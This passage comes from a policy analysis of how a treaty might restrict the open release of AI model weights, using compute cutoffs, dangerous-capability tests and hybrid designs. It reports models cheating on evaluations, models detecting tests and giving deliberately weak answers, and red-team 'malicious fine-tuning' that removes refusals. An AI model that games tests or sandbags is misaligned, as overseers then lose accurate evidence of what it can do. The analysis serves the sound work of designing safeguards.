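The second case matters most for open models, since a small model with published weights may have gained much of its capability from a large closed one. A per-run count leaves out the compute used to train the large model. Aguirre can include it in his causal-graph count because his cap is so high. In a treaty with a 10^24 limit, the same count would outlaw nearly every model that had learned from a frontier system, however weak the result.

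His rule is also hard to apply to text from the internet, much of which now comes from chatbots. Developers must trace each AI-written text back to the model that wrote it, stopping only where a human has made "a significant change". If someone copies a chatbot's answer into a forum without editing it, and a developer later collects the forum's pages as training data, a strict reading of the rule requires the developer to add the chatbot's entire training compute, which they have no way of knowing. It would be more practical to count AI-written text only when the developer generated or bought it for training.

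Aguirre leaves out the compute used in trials that people discard after judging the results, which is reasonable if the concern is what went into the final model. Scher and colleagues have reason to include it, because they want to slow the discovery of better methods, and running many trials is one way to find them.

Under MIRI's agreement, a developer must submit a compute estimate before a monitored run, along with its training code to support the estimate. Keep the Future Human also suggests "attested training", which produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used. This proof would help most with a release clause, because the regulator would be checking runs that finished months ago and may have taken place in several countries.

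A sensible rule for that clause would count all operations, in any numerical format, from every training run whose results remain in the published parameters, plus the compute the developer used to generate training data. A separate rule could cover distillation, for example by requiring capability tests for any model distilled from one above the cutoff.

### Whether compute is a good enough proxy

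In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute cutoffs in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, and Sara Hooker criticised them in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*.

Heim and Koessler, as Scholefield and colleagues summarise them, see training compute as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look. They found the other measures they considered harder to use, because architecture is hard to quantify, there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and parameter counts are harder to monitor. MIRI gives a similar defence, adapted from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote. MIRI argues that compute roughly tracks capability, and that developers who estimate their total in advance are unlikely to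 cross the line by accident. Compute also tracks cost, so the rules mostly affect people who can pay for large runs.

Hooker objects that the link between compute and capability is only an observed pattern. With better data and algorithms, a model can be more capable than one trained with more compute. To address this, Heim and Koessler propose revising the threshold often, perhaps "every couple of months", while MIRI proposes restricting research into better algorithms, which should make compute a steadier guide to capability. But a country that adopted only a release ban would leave its laboratories free to improve their methods, and Hooker's objection would apply in full.

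Supporters of the filter argument also sometimes overlook that it depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. A filter's mistakes are tolerable if the next step is an examination, because a harmless model should pass it. Crossing the threshold leads to an audit under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, but to a ban under the 2023 treaty. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists even milder uses, such as treating compute as one sign in a court case that a developer could have foreseen a harm. The evidence for compute as a proxy may be strong enough to justify an audit but not a ban. Defenders of a flat ban need MIRI's extra premise that the possible harm is bad enough to justify stopping many harmless models.

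A second objection is that the risk from a model depends on more than its capability, just as its capability depends on more than compute. Cohere makes this argument in *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer based on Hooker's paper. Cohere develops AI models itself, so it has a stake in the outcome, but the point is right. One possible conclusion is that governments should regulate how people use AI instead of regulating the models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as one side of a central debate in AI policy, and warns that rules on use can be just as onerous as rules on models, often much more so. With open weights, there is also no way to monitor everyone who has downloaded a model, so rules on use could mostly be enforced only after the harm.

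Hooker's third complaint, that it is unclear how to count FLOP, is mostly a criticism of poor drafting. The 32-bit definition in the 2023 treaty shows how much damage poor drafting can do, but careful wording can remove much of the ambiguity, as the later MIRI definition shows.

Reasoning models raise a harder problem because they spend extra computation on each question and can solve problems that they would fail if they answered at once. A training total leaves out this inference compute, which comes after training. Scholefield and colleagues describe an ongoing disagreement over whether a threshold should cover only pre-training or also take account of post-training and use, citing Hooker and, for contrast, Heim and Koessler.

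A limit on post-training compute would stop some ways of making a reasoning model but not others. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its base model, V3, took about 3.3 × 10^24. If the two estimates are comparable, turning V3 into R1 took at least 2 × 10^23 FLOP, even allowing for rounding. That is above MIRI's post-training cap, so the cap would have stopped it. But a reasoning model can also be made by fine-tuning on about 1,000 worked examples, which would use only a tiny fraction of the cap, even for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

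Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They cite OpenAI's o-series reasoning models as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on large training runs. They think their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but they add that a method that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning could arrive with little warning.

Aguirre is the only one of these drafters who limits inference directly, at 10^20 FLOP per second. This caps how fast a model can run but not how long. A data centre running at 10^19 FLOP per second, a tenth of the limit, could work on one problem for thirty days and use 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about eight times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Keep the Future Human defines a suitable measure, the total compute behind a given output, but its example sets no cap on it.

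A cap on inference, the computation a model uses to answer each question, would be hard to apply to an open model because the developer cannot know how much other people will use. So inference can't be part of the count when the developer applies to publish. A drafter can set the training cutoff lower to leave a margin, or require testers to let the model use plenty of computation on each question before they decide that it is safe.

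### Signs of a badly set cutoff

Lawyers at LawAI, an institute for law and AI policy, call a rule "misspecified" when its proxy has stopped working, either because the rule was drafted carelessly or because the technology changed. Such a rule can become useless or do harm. A treaty body could watch for this "governance misspecification" using information it would already have.

If a cutoff is too low, it will cover harmless models. Under MIRI's agreement, the number of requests for exceptions would be a rough measure of this problem. If the technical body approves nearly all of them, the cutoff probably covers the wrong projects. Refusals are harder to interpret, because they may mean either that the developers were dangerous or that the officials were cautious.

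A cutoff that is too high or out of date will miss dangerous models, and detecting this requires evidence from models below the cutoff. Article XIII of MIRI's agreement provides for evaluations of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly so that the technical body can follow progress and adjust the thresholds. A new model below the limit that matches the test results of older models well above it would be a warning sign. The 2023 treaty has no such evaluation programme, though its yearly conference could ask for one.

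Developers may also start declaring run after run just below the cutoff, at 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Some of this is innocent, because people who want the best legal model will use the whole allowance. It is more worrying when their other spending also changes. For example, a developer that stays at 9 × 10^23 FLOP while generating ten times as much synthetic data has probably moved its effort to work that the treaty does not count. Changing the counting rule is a better remedy than lowering the cutoff, which would do little to address this shift.

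## Writing a trigger based on dangerous-capability tests

Testing the finished model avoids the main weakness of a compute cutoff, because testers don't need to know whether an ability came from a long training run, better data or imitation of a larger model. Whether a model passed would depend on what it could do, such as help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and not on its size.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to base their training limits on tests for dangerous capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

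They also draw on arms control to argue for counting FLOP instead, because numerical caps prevent disputes about what qualitative language means. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, limited underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons. The two governments could disagree about the size of a particular explosion, but not about the limit. Under a treaty that banned "dangerous" models, governments could disagree about both what "dangerous" means and whether a particular model fits the definition.

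Their own agreement refers to AI capabilities in two places. It defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which nobody could safely test. Article II therefore presumes that anyone who develops AI above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector only has to prove the FLOP count. Article IV lets the technical body pause an approved training run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but doesn't define "worrisome". That may be good enough for a pause, which officials can lift a week later, but a company facing a permanent ban on publishing its model would want to know in advance which abilities count.

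A release clause avoids the prediction problem, because testers can examine the finished model, but the drafter still has to deal with the vagueness.

### What the clause has to settle

A usable capability trigger specifies a harm and how much help from the model, or how much independent action by it, is too much. It also specifies the test, how hard testers must try to elicit the capability, which version of the model they examine and the safety margin. It sets out who does the testing and what follows from a positive or an uncertain result. Existing texts provide plenty of material on the harm but much less on the other elements.

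*A Narrow Path* states several of its safety conditions as capabilities. It would ban AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of their environment, and "unbounded" AIs, and it would keep general intelligence below the superhuman level. According to an online exchange about the paper, the first ban applies only to systems produced by mathematical optimisation. This excludes hand-written software but includes every large language model, so a broad reading could outlaw an open coding assistant that AI researchers find useful. The ban on AIs that can break out makes little sense for published weights, because anyone can download and run them anywhere, which leaves no fixed environment to break out of.

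The campaign for AI red lines that some 200 experts and former officials backed at first now has more than 300 prominent signatories. Its organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, give examples of possible prohibitions in *Global Call for AI Red Lines* but do not endorse any particular one. Their cyber example comes closest to a ban on open release. It would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, and it lists three abilities that should count at a minimum:

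- large-scale social-engineering attacks to steal login details, in a form that novices could use
- complete, autonomous attacks on hardened infrastructure
- finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them

The third ability depends partly on how quickly hospitals and power companies install updates. That is reasonable to consider, but it means a developer could not show compliance by testing the model alone.

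Two of the other examples would need more work before they could go into a treaty. One prohibits deploying systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction, but a chemistry textbook also does that to some degree. The other prohibits developing systems that people cannot immediately terminate after losing control of them. Nobody can terminate every copy of an open model, so a literal reading would ban all open models, however weak.

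AI companies have defined more precise levels for their own use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's definition of "High" capability in biology, which a model reaches if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that allows them to create known biological threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could have done without the model.

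Whether a treaty covers a model can depend on the words "novices" and "known". The AI company Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* of June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for *novel* chemical and biological weapons. A treaty whose only test was whether a model gives significant help would have covered Mythos 5, while one that used Anthropic's threshold would not.

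Company thresholds also have different consequences from a treaty ban. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a capability threshold as the point at which an ability would pose severe risk and "require new mitigations". OpenAI's rule for its highest cyber level, "Critical", is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at that level on 1 September 2026, as it explained in *Path to Astra*, and began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. That arrangement depends on OpenAI keeping the weights private, so the same test result could justify both a restricted closed release and a complete ban on open release.

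The table lists the closest existing wording or practice for each part of the clause. The entry for the version tested comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the company's open models. The entries for margin and tester come from an August 2025 safety framework on METR's website (METR, 2025).

| Part of the clause | Closest existing wording or practice | What a treaty would need to add |
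|---|---|---|
| Harm | *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: attacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction | A closed list |
| Level of help | OpenAI's High level: "meaningful counterfactual uplift" to novices | A number, such as a doubling of the success rate |
| Test | Wallace and colleagues: harmless tasks that stand in for steps towards a weapon | Evidence connecting scores to real harm |
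| Elicitation | Wallace and colleagues: an attacker with a seven-figure budget in dollars | The same minimum effort for every developer |
| Version | OpenAI: the model as a malicious party could modify it | Proof that the tested and published files match |
| Safety margin | Framework hosted by METR: margins "based on uncertainty levels" | A size, or a method for calculating it |
| Tester | Framework hosted by METR: outside assessment "may inform decisions" | "Must" in place of "may" |
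| Result | OpenAI's Critical level: "halt further development" until there are adequate safeguards | A rule for uncertain results |

### Testing what others could make of the model

Developers of open models have often reported how frequently their models refuse unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released version. A company with a closed model can reasonably test the product as sold, including its filters, because customers can't replace the weights. Someone who downloads an open model can retrain it, so testers need to measure what it could do after retraining.

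OpenAI tried to do this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time. The attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. The researchers then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They call this "malicious fine-tuning" and did not release the resulting models.

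The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while performance on a general science test held up. For biology, they then trained it further on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking-competition puzzles, with access to a terminal and a browser. They held back the professional-level puzzles for a final test.

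One biology result shows why it matters which version is tested. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while experts scored about 20%. After malicious fine-tuning, the model beat the experts. A treaty tester who examined only the released version would have recorded a zero for a model that could be fine-tuned to outperform experts on the same questions.

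The fine-tuned model did less well at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, scoring below the experts. The researchers mainly compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to find in writing) but scored lower on the other internal biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

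The cyber training achieved very little. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model must chain many steps, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

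OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The study is good evidence for that conclusion, and a much more serious test than counting refusals. But the model came closer to High in biology than "below High" suggests. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, another of its systems, as High in biology, and gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on the outside tests. A treaty with a generous safety margin might well have blocked the release.

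Wallace and colleagues also list reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try adding back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology in several of the datasets, and to look for signs that this had helped, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. The two had similar general ability and did about equally well in biology. Filtering is attractive for open models because fine-tuning cannot simply undo it, but a developer should not get credit for it under a treaty without evidence that it lowered the test results.

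The study also gives drafters a way to decide how hard testers should try to elicit dangerous capabilities. By MIRI's rough estimate, 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, so a seven-figure budget buys at least ten times the 10^23 FLOP that its agreement would allow for post-training. If inspectors could reliably enforce that cap, testers could justify simulating a poorer attacker. If the treaty restricted only release, anyone could legally rent the chips and train a released model further, so the testers' budget should match that of the richest attacker the treaty is meant to stop.

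Whatever their budget, testers can't use methods that haven't been invented yet. A cheap way of turning Llama 3.1 405B into a reasoning model, for example, appeared months after the model's release. A treaty body could estimate how much later methods raise scores by using current ones to retest open models from one or two years earlier. If scores typically rise by ten points, a model that is now three points below the limit has little margin.

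### Absolute and marginal triggers

OpenAI asked two questions about gpt-oss. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune it to reach High. This is an absolute test, because the answer doesn't depend on any other model. The second was whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. This is a marginal test, and OpenAI found that on most evaluations another open model already scored at or near the same level.

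A decent argument for marginal tests is that if an equally capable model is already available for download, banning the next one deprives people of a useful tool without denying much to a terrorist. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal harm extra weight because nobody can do much about an open model after its release. Their comparison was fairly strict, since they fine-tuned their own model, gpt-oss, but not its open competitors, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others.

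The problem arises when a regulator applies the test to one release after another. Suppose experts place the danger line at 60 points on some test and the best open model scores 40. The marginal rule allows any release that scores at most 5 points above the best open model, so the next release can score up to 45. The absolute rule allows any release that scores at least 8 points below the danger line, so the limit is 52.

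| Release | Best open score beforehand | New score | Marginal rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 45 | Lawful | Lawful |
| Second | 45 | 50 | Lawful | Lawful |
| Third | 50 | 55 | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Fourth | 55 | 60 | Lawful | Unlawful |

The fourth release reaches the danger line although no release was a large step up from the one before. The baseline can't fall again, because the earlier models are still on people's computers. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually push open models to high or critical capability levels without any clear jump. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

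Requiring a new model to be "no worse than models already available" would slow the rise in open models' dangerous capabilities but not stop it. Some of the confidence intervals in the gpt-oss study were several points wide, so a tester could easily judge a model equal when it was really three points better. Developers can also improve on different tests. gpt-oss was close to existing open models on most tests but significantly better on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. If a model can pass by matching existing models on most tests, the next developer can improve on another one, and after a few rounds open models have improved on all of them.

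Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI's decision because it relied on a "moving target", was tied to the company's own framework and had no outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Such releases would be a serious problem for a treaty with a marginal trigger, because a laboratory in a non-member country could publish a stronger model without testing it, and every laboratory in a member country would then be free to match it.

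An absolute trigger doesn't have this weakness, but it can become pointless. If a model above the line is already widely available, continuing to ban equally capable models mostly punishes the developers who obeyed. A government should still have to decide openly to allow their release. The treaty could permit an exception when testers find that an open model has already crossed the line, provided that the parties vote for it and it has an expiry date. The testers would also need to compare more than scores, since a new model that is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune may add to the danger even if it is no more capable.

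A marginal test is still useful alongside an absolute one. If a model is well below the threshold but much more capable than any open predecessor, testers should examine it for longer, because they have less experience of what people will do with it.

The example's 8-point margin allows 4 points for statistical error and 4 for abilities that the testers failed to bring out. These sizes are realistic. In the cyber part of the gpt-oss study, no additional elicitation method added more than 4 percentage points. But the example allows nothing for future elicitation methods, so a real margin should probably be bigger.

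### How far to trust a score

A trigger based on test scores assumes that the scores are related to real harm. Most of the tests in the gpt-oss study were harmless substitutes for important steps towards a weapon, and a good score on them doesn't show that a model would help someone in a laboratory.

A more direct method is to give some novices access to AI and see whether they do better than others without it. Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in February 2026, in which 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, four people with AI and five without it completed the sequence. An analysis done after the fact estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval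 from 0.74 to 2.62.

The result is somewhat reassuring about the mid-2025 models used in the trial, which did well on many written biology tests but gave these novices no clear advantage in practice. But the interval runs from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. When a study is this uncertain, who bears the burden of proof matters more than where a treaty sets the threshold. If a treaty forbade publishing any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success, a developer could publish on this evidence if regulators had to prove the doubling, but not if the developer had to rule it out.

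A bigger trial would help but would be expensive. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% requires about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Trials are also slow, and the companies had released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published theirs. Instead of requiring a trial for every release, it would make more sense to run a large one every year or two and use it to learn which scores on cheaper tests correspond to real help.

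Tests of autonomous work have a different problem, which is that the results can depend heavily on the scoring method. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of between 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR does not consider the figures robust. If a treaty set the threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, whether the model exceeded it would depend on the scoring rule.

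Models cheat on tests often enough that the trigger should specify how to score cheating. Scher and colleagues cite several studies in which current models, especially reasoning models, exploited unintended solutions despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. There is no obviously correct way to score such a result. A model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can do the task, but finding it may have required the kind of hacking skill that worries the drafters. For a release clause, the cautious rule is to use the higher score until the testers have closed the loophole and rerun the test. In the gpt-oss study, the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions to the hacking puzzles and reported no cheating with the browser.

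Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual or give deliberately weak answers to questions about dangerous subjects. Weak answers are the worse problem for a capability trigger, because they look just like a lack of ability. Refusals are visible, so the gpt-oss testers could read the ones behind the zero and knew they had to train them away.

Testers of an open model have an advantage here because they can train its weights on similar tasks, rewarding correct answers. If a little training makes the score jump, the model probably had the ability all along. This should catch many cases, but a model that never answers correctly could escape detection, because training can only reward correct answers that the model gives. Testers can also make the tasks look more like ordinary work and compare results across several differently designed tests.

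### Who tests, and what happens when they can't tell

Many of these choices involve judgement, which is a good reason not to leave them to the developer. OpenAI designed the gpt-oss study, carried out most of it and then decided on the release. SecureBio's participation helped, but OpenAI did not have to accept an outside verdict. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Outsiders also cannot verify that companies with safety frameworks follow them.

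*Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly with a role for the existing network of government AI safety institutes. That would help with commercial pressure but not with national pressure, since a government institute may not want to block its own country's leading company. Two teams from rival countries could each test the model, and the more worrying result would decide. Developers will object to showing unreleased weights to a foreign government, but the objection is weaker for an open release, because that government would get the weights on release anyway. The teams could still work at the developer's site and leave without copies, in case the model fails the tests and is not released.

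The test questions should stay secret, because developers who have seen them can train a model to do badly on them, and because detailed questions about weapons are themselves dangerous. For their troubleshooting test, Wallace and colleagues asked biologists to write out procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, and kept 52 of them. A treaty could name the harm and the danger line in its main text, describe the type of test in an annex, and leave the questions to the testers.

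An uncertain test result should block publication until the testers resolve it, since a mistaken refusal can be corrected later, unlike a mistaken release. For the same reason, a release clause should not copy the rule in MIRI's *Article IV* that treats thirty days without a response as approval. Developers still need some protection against officials who never decide, such as a deadline for the first round of tests and a right to have a second team test the model.

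With those choices made, the core of the clause could be quite short:

> No person shall publish the weights of an AI model unless testers appointed under Annex A have found that a person spending up to [amount] to modify the model could not enable it to (a) give a novice substantial help in creating a known biological or chemical weapon, or (b) carry out a complete attack on critical infrastructure without human direction. Annex A shall define substantial help and set the safety margin. The testers shall examine the file that the developer intends to publish. If they cannot reach a finding, the prohibition continues to apply.

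The requirement about the file is easy to satisfy. Testers can record the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file is altered, and anyone can check the published copy against it. The requirement would also fix a small weakness of the gpt-oss study, which used a near-final version of the model.

The clause is much too broad in another respect, because it applies to every model. By July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, and nobody will spend millions of dollars attacking each one. One solution, from a template METR offers to developers, is to start with cheap screening tests and move to intensive ones only when a model does too well on them. Even the cheap tests would need staff and a queue, so a treaty also needs a way to decide which models testers can safely ignore.

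## Combining compute cutoffs with capability tests

Training compute is an obvious way to decide which models don't need testing, because counting FLOP is much cheaper than testing for dangerous abilities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that a regulator can also verify the count afterwards. LawAI advises lawmakers to combine compute thresholds with exemptions, tiered duties and more than one definition of a covered model.

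Combining a compute cutoff with a capability test can either narrow or widen a ban on release. A clause that forbids release if a model exceeds the cutoff *and* shows dangerous capabilities in testing covers fewer models than either criterion would alone. Replacing "and" with "or" makes the clause cover more models than either would alone.

### Four designs

| Design | Rule for open release | Purpose | Closest existing text |
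|---|---|---|---|
| Compute selects, tests decide | Testers examine models above the cutoff and block the dangerous ones | Save testing effort and spare harmless large models | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
| Either trigger is enough | A model stays closed if it exceeds the cutoff or a test flags it | Block as many dangerous models as possible | PauseAI proposal |
| Compute cap beside a capability ban | One article bans models above the cap and another bans named abilities at any size | Cover dangers that the cap misses | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* |
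| Rebuttable presumption | A model above the cutoff counts as dangerous until its developer shows otherwise | Make the developer produce the evidence | EU AI Act |

A clause that applies when a model crosses either the compute cutoff or the capability threshold imposes the same ban in both cases. A separate capability ban can forbid different acts, and it stays in force if the parties later raise or abolish the compute cap.

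If a treaty presumes that models above the compute cutoff are too dangerous to release, a developer whose test results are unclear may not release its model. If the treaty instead makes release depend on test results, the drafter has to specify whether a model with unclear results may be released, which is easy to forget.

### Who decides under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues would require audits of every model above the compute threshold, including military ones. Government AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test each model during development, at intervals the institutes approve. These testers would have more access than ordinary users, up to the weights and the ability to fine-tune them. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. Unlike several other drafts, this one does not exempt a joint international laboratory.

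The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. They may ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level. The next sentence requires a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, even though "should be convinced" suggests a presumption of danger. The text doesn't cover cases where an institute is unconvinced but has not found the model dangerous. Such cases could easily be the usual outcome, since Britain's institute has stated that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

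Using this mechanism for open models would require two more changes. The pause applies to "development", so a company could argue it may still publish a finished model. And although the abstract gives the institutes authority to pause development, the recommendations leave enforcement to the states, including the state where the company is based. An institute may have full access only to models from its own country, so Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes would have to recognise each other's results.

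### Bans that apply at any size

The ban on human-level AI and superintelligence in Article II(4) of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* extends to "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", so its wording covers small models that the compute cap misses. But the treaty doesn't say how to test for such systems or who would do it. It defines human-level AI as matching people "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", without specifying how many tasks or which people. Two governments could therefore disagree in good faith about whether a chatbot was legal.

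The treaty also uses compute to select some models for capability checks. The safeguards it suggests for models between its two compute thresholds include predicting dangerous capabilities. Under Article XI(1), states may add national rules based on benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities. These rules would not bind other states, so a developer could publish a model from a more lenient country.

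A policy brief from ControlAI, whose head co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, proposes combining licensing with bans on named capabilities. The licensing rules would use compute thresholds and benchmarks of general intelligence, and an AI Safety Board would define the thresholds and the capabilities that require a licence. The brief also proposes prohibiting "unbounded" AIs, which it defines as systems for which there are no robust arguments that they "won't use the capabilities of concern".

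That wording works better for closed models than for open ones, because a model could satisfy it by reliably refusing, and retraining removes refusals. A licence for open release should require evidence that the model lacks the ability, even after further training.

### MIRI's pause power and exceptions

Scher and colleagues leave much more to officials' judgement. When a monitored run shows worrisome capabilities, the technical body in MIRI's draft treaty can pause a whole class of training runs, including similar work at other laboratories. The pause lasts until the body considers it safe to continue.

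But every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, may veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, this would let each country veto a pause on its own companies' training runs. Either country's inspectors can refuse approval beforehand, so each government could keep a rival's run from starting. But it could not be sure of stopping a run midway, when worrying evidence is most likely to appear. Negotiators could fix this by exempting pause orders from the veto for, say, the first sixty days.

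The technical body can also make exceptions to the 10^24 cap for safety evaluations and self-driving vehicles, and it can give similar projects below the cap a presumption of approval. These decisions depend on a project's purpose, and a safe purpose is weak evidence that a model is safe to publish. For example, a model for designing medicines may also be good at designing poisons. A release clause should therefore cover models exempted from the training ban.

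Developers also have no way to use test results to rebut the agreement's presumption that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence.

### The hybrid already in force in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold but lets developers contest the resulting classification. Under Article 51, as quoted in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act classes such a model as one with systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer can then argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally does not present systemic risks, and the Commission may accept or reject that argument.

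The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters, the data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmark results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is
- the number of users, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU

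The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation. In effect, the Act combines a rebuttable presumption with a rule that either trigger is enough, because a small model can still be covered for its capabilities or reach.

Reach is an awkward criterion for open models. A company that sells access knows how many businesses have registered, but a developer who publishes weights has only a rough idea of who is using them. It is also too late to withdraw an open model by the time it has 10,000 business users.

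Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute figure when technical progress makes this necessary, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The EU can therefore update the figure without passing a new law. Few international treaties have a central executive with comparable powers.

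The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. If a model does, its developer must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not make the developer wait for the Commission's answer before publishing. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice addresses the difficulty of monitoring an open model after release by encouraging safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model.

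Under the Act's original timetable, the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers took effect a year later. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the amendment postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover particular uses, such as recruitment, and are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

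A treaty could borrow the EU's presumption and its power to designate smaller models, but it would have to change the timing. The EU can impose further duties on a company after a release because it is regulating a product on its market. A treaty that aims to keep dangerous weights off the internet has to forbid publication until the developer has rebutted the presumption.

### A worked example with invented numbers

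Suppose developers want to publish 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute cutoff flags 9 of the dangerous models and 40 of the safe ones. A capability test flags 80% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of safe ones (its specificity). Assume for now that the test is equally accurate above and below the cutoff.

If a ban requires both triggers, it blocks:

9 × 0.8 = 7.2 dangerous models

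40 × 0.1 = 4 safe models

If either trigger is enough, it blocks everything above the cutoff plus whatever the test flags below it:

9 + (1 × 0.8) = 9.8 dangerous models

40 + (150 × 0.1) = 55 safe models

| Rule | Dangerous models blocked, of 10 | Safe models blocked, of 190 | Models to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 9 | 40 | 0 |
| Test alone | 8 | 19 | 200 |
| Both required | 7.2 | 4 | 49 |
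| Either is enough | 9.8 | 55 | 151 |

The fractions are averages over many such groups of models. If an intensive test costs $1 million, roughly the low end of the budget that OpenAI's researchers imagined for an attacker, testing costs $49 million when both triggers are required and $200 million when every model is tested.

Blocking models that meet either criterion, rather than only those that meet both, stops 2.6 more dangerous models and 51 more safe ones, or about twenty safe models for each dangerous one. That tradeoff may be reasonable if "dangerous" means that a model could help someone start a pandemic, but it would be hard to defend if the word meant that a model could help someone write slightly better phishing emails.

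Requiring both triggers lets 2.8 dangerous models through. One is below the cutoff and never gets tested, and the test wrongly clears the other 1.8 on average. Adding a second testing team could reduce these wrong clearances. If either team can flag a model and their mistakes are unrelated, their combined sensitivity is 96% and their specificity 81%. Requiring both triggers would then block 8.6 dangerous models and 7.6 safe ones. The cutoff alone blocks slightly more dangerous models, but about five times as many safe ones. Real teams share methods and would share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

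Retests have the opposite effect. Suppose that a developer can resubmit a model until it passes, and that each test is a fresh 20% chance for a dangerous model. After three attempts, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

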